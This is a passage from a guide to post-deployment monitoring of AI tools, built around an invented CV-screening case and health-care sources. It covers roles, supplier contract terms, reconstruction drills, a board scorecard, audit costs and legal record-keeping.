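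Stanford Health Care runs a programme of this kind, which *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) divides into system integrity, performance and impact. Ordinary IT tools can do much of the integrity monitoring, but people who know the work have to judge impact, which is whether the system still benefits clinicians and patients. Keyes and colleagues also found it difficult to fit monitoring into organisations whose departments define success differently. In the CV case, recruiters may want speed while compliance wants equal treatment, so the plan should name the person who settles such conflicts.

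### Who does what

| Function | Work | Decision it makes |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Builds logs and alerts; preserves evidence; restores old versions | Whether a release is technically ready |
| Product, or the department that uses the tool | Owns the plan; reviews outputs and complaints | Whether to change, restrict or stop the tool |
| Compliance | Translates legal duties into the plan; tracks deadlines and contracts | How severe an incident is, and whether to report it to an authority |
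| Internal audit | Tests the records and runs drills | What to test, and when |
| Board | Reviews the scorecard; provides money and staff | How much risk the company accepts |

The technology leader is responsible for ensuring that the records exist and are complete, and the compliance officer for ensuring that they would satisfy an outsider. Internal audit should not write the plan, because it would later have to judge its own work.

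This division will not suit every system. Kim and colleagues include a matrix of roles and project stages in their assurance framework but leave its cells empty because responsibilities vary between systems. One person may also fill several roles.

A company with many language-model tools may want a central monitoring team, as *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) recommends for health care. The team would work with each department on the data it needs, and someone would be accountable for finding the cause when performance declines. The team could notice that three tools got worse on the same day because they share a model.

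Stopping a tool should be easier than restarting it. Either R. Haddad or T. Okafor can suspend the CV tool, and requiring compliance to agree before it is restarted would be a sensible addition.

### A real guide for deployers

In March 2026, the Royal College of Radiologists, a British professional body, published *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, a guide for hospital departments that use AI on medical images. An expert panel wrote it and considered 129 comments from a public consultation. Under the guide, each department should name a person who is responsible for monitoring and reports regularly to the clinical director. Monitoring then has four steps.

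1. **Create an inventory.** UK regulations already require one for software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation. It lists the software company, the brand name, the current version, and the years in which the hospital first installed the product and the current version.
2. **Define what to monitor.** The guide uses "three Ps": people (do staff use the tool as intended?), process (does it handle every relevant image promptly?) and product (are its findings accurate?).
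3. **Set up data collection.** Departments compare outputs with a reference such as pathology results, track disagreements between AI and doctors, and watch for changes in patients, scanners and referrals.
4. **Act on problems.** Staff use the hospital's existing incident system, report adverse incidents to the regulator independently of the supplier, and discuss errors at learning meetings.

In one of the guide's examples, disagreement between AI and doctors about collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two audits. The department then reviews the cases and temporarily watches all such findings more closely. With only 100 cases in each audit, the rise could easily be due to chance, so a review is a better first response than withdrawing the tool.

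Two further cases show why the inventory needs version numbers. In one, a hospital made a routine upgrade to the mammography software that supplied images to an AI tool. The tool itself hadn't changed, but the share of women it flagged for recall tripled, to nearly half of all studies. In the other, an update to an AI tool changed the number of lung nodules it found in 80% of the scans that staff compared. For about 20% of patients, the new size measurements differed enough to alter their follow-up care. The CV tool's inventory entry should therefore include the applicant portal and the file converter that feed it.

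The Royal College of Radiologists also provides questions for suppliers, paraphrased and shortened here.

| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| Performance | How has the supplier tested the tool in UK clinics since release? How does it detect a decline? Will it support local audits? |
| Regulation | Can the department see the surveillance plan, or a summary, and the record of known hazards? |
| Reporting | Which measures do customers receive? How can users report errors, and how does the supplier investigate them? |
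| Incidents | Does the supplier collect incidents from all its sites and tell its customers? Will it help with reports to the regulator? |
| Updates | How does it announce them? Does it test performance again afterwards, or when a hospital changes its scanners? |
| Bias | How does performance differ by sex, age, ethnicity and deprivation, and what has the supplier done about it? |
| Training | How does it explain the tool's known limits, and does it train new users? |
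| Platforms | If another company's platform runs the tool, who produces the monitoring data? |

Almost all of these would work for a CV tool. The question about other sites is especially useful, because an employer cannot otherwise learn that the tool has failed elsewhere. The guide is professional advice, though, and does not show that departments following it catch more faults.

### What to put in the supplier contract

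A supplier that gives cooperative answers to a questionnaire may still refuse to hand over a log later, so the contract should cover at least the following. The periods are suggestions.

| Term | Suggested content |
|---|---|
| Notice of model changes | 30 days' notice of a new model, new instructions or new settings; same-day notice of emergency fixes; access to the old version for comparison |
| Access to logs | All entries for a named decision within five working days, in a readable format |
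| Incident notice | Notice within 24 hours of a fault that may affect the customer, even if another customer found it |
| Retention | A period for each kind of record, and no deletion of records under dispute |
| Audit rights | One examination a year and another after a serious fault, including access to the supplier's own suppliers where possible |
| Use of data | Whether the supplier may train models on the customer's data |
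| Exit | Export of records, help with the transition, and a date for deleting the remaining data |

*Paying for clinical AI* notes that a low price can understate what a hospital gives up, because the vendor may also get commercial rights to its clinical data. The exit terms matter even if the product works. Wang and Wang describe a chatbot that hospital staff launched in December 2023. The hospital closed it in February 2025 because few people used it and other systems did much the same job.

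A small customer may be unable to change a standard contract, but it can still ask the supplier for written answers, record any refusal and run more tests of its own. If the supplier won't give notice of model changes or provide logs, the customer should hesitate to use the tool for decisions about people.

### The reconstruction drill

In a reconstruction drill, one person picks a past output at random and times how long a colleague takes to work out the version, settings, approver and outcome. This tests more than whether a log entry still exists.

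The person who draws the case should use a list kept outside the AI system, as in the outside audit of the CV tool. The colleague should not have built the log. Holding some drills while the main expert is on holiday also helps, because a record that only one engineer can interpret will be useless once she leaves.

In the invented case, A. Silva of internal audit draws an application from the applicant database on 10 December 2026. The tool scored it on 6 November. K. Weber, an analyst, has to reconstruct what happened.

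| Fact | What Weber finds | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Tool 4.3, with the dated version of the language model | 4 minutes |
| Settings | Instructions, version 17; shortlist cutoff of 55, in an email from October | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Approver | T. Okafor approved the release; no record of who approved the cutoff | 9 minutes |
| Outcome | Score of 52; J. Novak rejected the applicant on 9 November | 6 minutes |

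The drill took about two and a half hours, nearly all of it spent looking for one email. As a simple fix, recruiters must now enter every new cutoff in the change record, with the name of the person who approved it.

Drills are useful for finding a broken process, but they give a poor estimate of how many records are incomplete. Even after five successful drills on randomly chosen cases, up to 45% of the records could be unusable, at 95% confidence.

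### A scorecard for the CV tool

The board doesn't need every measurement. This invented scorecard covers October to December 2026, and the board discusses it in January.

| Measure | Target | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled checks completed | 39 of 39 | 37 | Two weekly scans for hidden instructions missed; L. Brandt now has a deputy |
| Applications accounted for | 60,000 of 60,000 | 59,991 | T. Okafor to trace the missing nine by 29 January |
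| Qualified people in samples of 200 not recommended | At most 10 each month | 14, 13 and 9 | Second reading of affected job profiles |
| Alarms with the first step on time | 4 of 4 | 3 | October's second reading finished six days late |
| Changes with a complete record | 3 of 3 | 2 | New rule for shortlist cutoffs |
| Facts recovered in the drill | 4 of 4 | 3 | Approver of the cutoff missing; repeat in March |

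December's nine cases are within the limit, but the 95% interval runs from 2.4% to 8.3%, so the fall since October could be due to chance. The board should also not combine the rows into one overall grade, because good results for routine checks could then hide nine applications that nobody can find.

The scorecard has no row for whether recruiters open CVs before rejecting applicants, and in February the outside auditor finds that they often don't. The employer adds that row and gives internal audit one more row each quarter for a measure it chooses.

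### The cost in money and staff time

Companies often object that they can't afford all this. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed public figures. It describes a Stanford audit of two models that estimate patients' risk of dying, to help doctors decide whom to ask about their wishes for future care. The audit took 344 person-hours across three departments, an average of 115 each. In a KFF Health News article, Stanford's Nigam Shah gives 115 hours as the time needed to audit two models, but that is the average for one department.

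Expert judgement was a small part of this. In the two departments where the team had to message clinicians for their assessments, it spent about 24 hours on the requests and another 24 on rewarding replies with chocolate. The clinicians spent only six or seven hours answering. Data processing and analysis averaged 48 hours. Lu and colleagues estimate that repeating the work would take 75 hours per department, because they would not have to develop the code and presentations again.

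These are one academic hospital's estimates for a single audit, so they are useful for planning but a weak guide to what continuous monitoring would require. The audits lasted eight to ten months, although 115 hours is only about three weeks of full-time work. Much of the delay came from competing priorities and waiting for replies, so a company should request data access while it is still compiling its inventory.

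In the invented case, two recruiters each re-read 200 applications a month. At three minutes per application, that takes 20 hours in total. Reading all 20,000 applications once would take 1,000 hours, which is the most time the tool could save, so the check uses about 2% of that.

Monitoring can also prevent losses, though nobody has good figures on how often it does. Wang and Wang report that at UW Health, an American health system, the accuracy of diagnosis codes in AI-drafted notes fell from 79% to 35% after a template change. Staff noticed the drop through monitoring, redesigned the template and retrained users.

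The bigger mistake is to leave monitoring out of the price. Wang and Wang cite a review of 117 economic evaluations of AI, only 28% of which reported implementation costs. *Paying for clinical AI* describes a health system that gave more than 2,400 clinicians a note-taking tool at no apparent extra cost per user, but needed ten people for set-up, training and support. A company should budget for monitoring before it buys a tool, and treat the tool as too expensive if it is only worthwhile without monitoring.

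### Records that can help the other side in court

Rao and colleagues mention legal exposure as one reason companies hesitate to share data, and the worry is reasonable. A rejected applicant's lawyer could use a report that the CV tool had passed over 7% of a sample. If the employer had read that report and done nothing, it might be in a worse legal position than if it had never checked the tool.

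But having no records is risky too. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whom the employer had hired, but that a court may treat an employer's refusal to disclose anything as one of the facts that suggest discrimination. If those facts are strong enough, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate. In the United States, courts can penalise a company that fails to preserve relevant electronic records once it should expect a lawsuit.

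The company should write its records carefully and act on what they show. Analysts should record facts, such as "14 of 200 met every requirement", and leave out guesses they are rarely qualified to make, such as "the tool is probably illegal". The company should delete records on schedule but stop deleting them as soon as a dispute is likely. Lawyers can advise confidentially on a particular incident, within limits that vary by country. Sending every monthly check through them would make the records harder to audit and generally wouldn't keep the underlying facts secret.

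### Paperwork that replaces checking

Staff can fill in every form and still miss a fault. Participants in workshops run by Rao and colleagues raised the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are easiest to get. One participant asked how anyone can trust companies' internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures. Kim and colleagues also warn that companies may use assurance for show.

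This is the hardest of the three objections to answer, because more procedure can make the problem worse. One remedy is to begin each review meeting with five real applications, drawn at random, before anybody shows a chart. Another is to plant an error and see whether the monitoring catches it. If a measure has never led to a decision and misses the planted error, the owner should drop it. The monthly second reading also gives recruiters practice in judging CVs without the tool. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* recommends such practice for professionals' most important tasks.

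### A minimum for a small firm

Suppose a 15-person firm uses the same CV tool for 300 applications a month. It has no compliance officer or internal auditor, but the owner of the firm could do the following:

- keep a one-page list of AI tools, with versions and suppliers
- get the supplier's written answers on model changes, logs and incidents
- read 20 applications a month that the tool did not recommend, without seeing the scores, and write down the result and any action
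- email that page, without applicants' names, to the firm's outside accountant on the same day
- ask the accountant to choose one old application every six months for a reconstruction drill

The reading takes an hour a month, and the notes and complaints perhaps another. The accountant's copy would reveal later changes to the page.

The Royal College of Radiologists suggests that hospitals without advanced software can get "equivalent assurance on a smaller scale" from targeted manual review, but this overstates the assurance a small sample can give. If reviewers find no mistakes in 20 applications, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%. If they find none in 240 applications over a year, the upper limit falls to about 1.2%, provided that the tool and the applicants have not changed much.

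If the firm cannot spare two hours a month, it can do without the tool, but reading all 300 applications at three minutes each would then take 15 hours.
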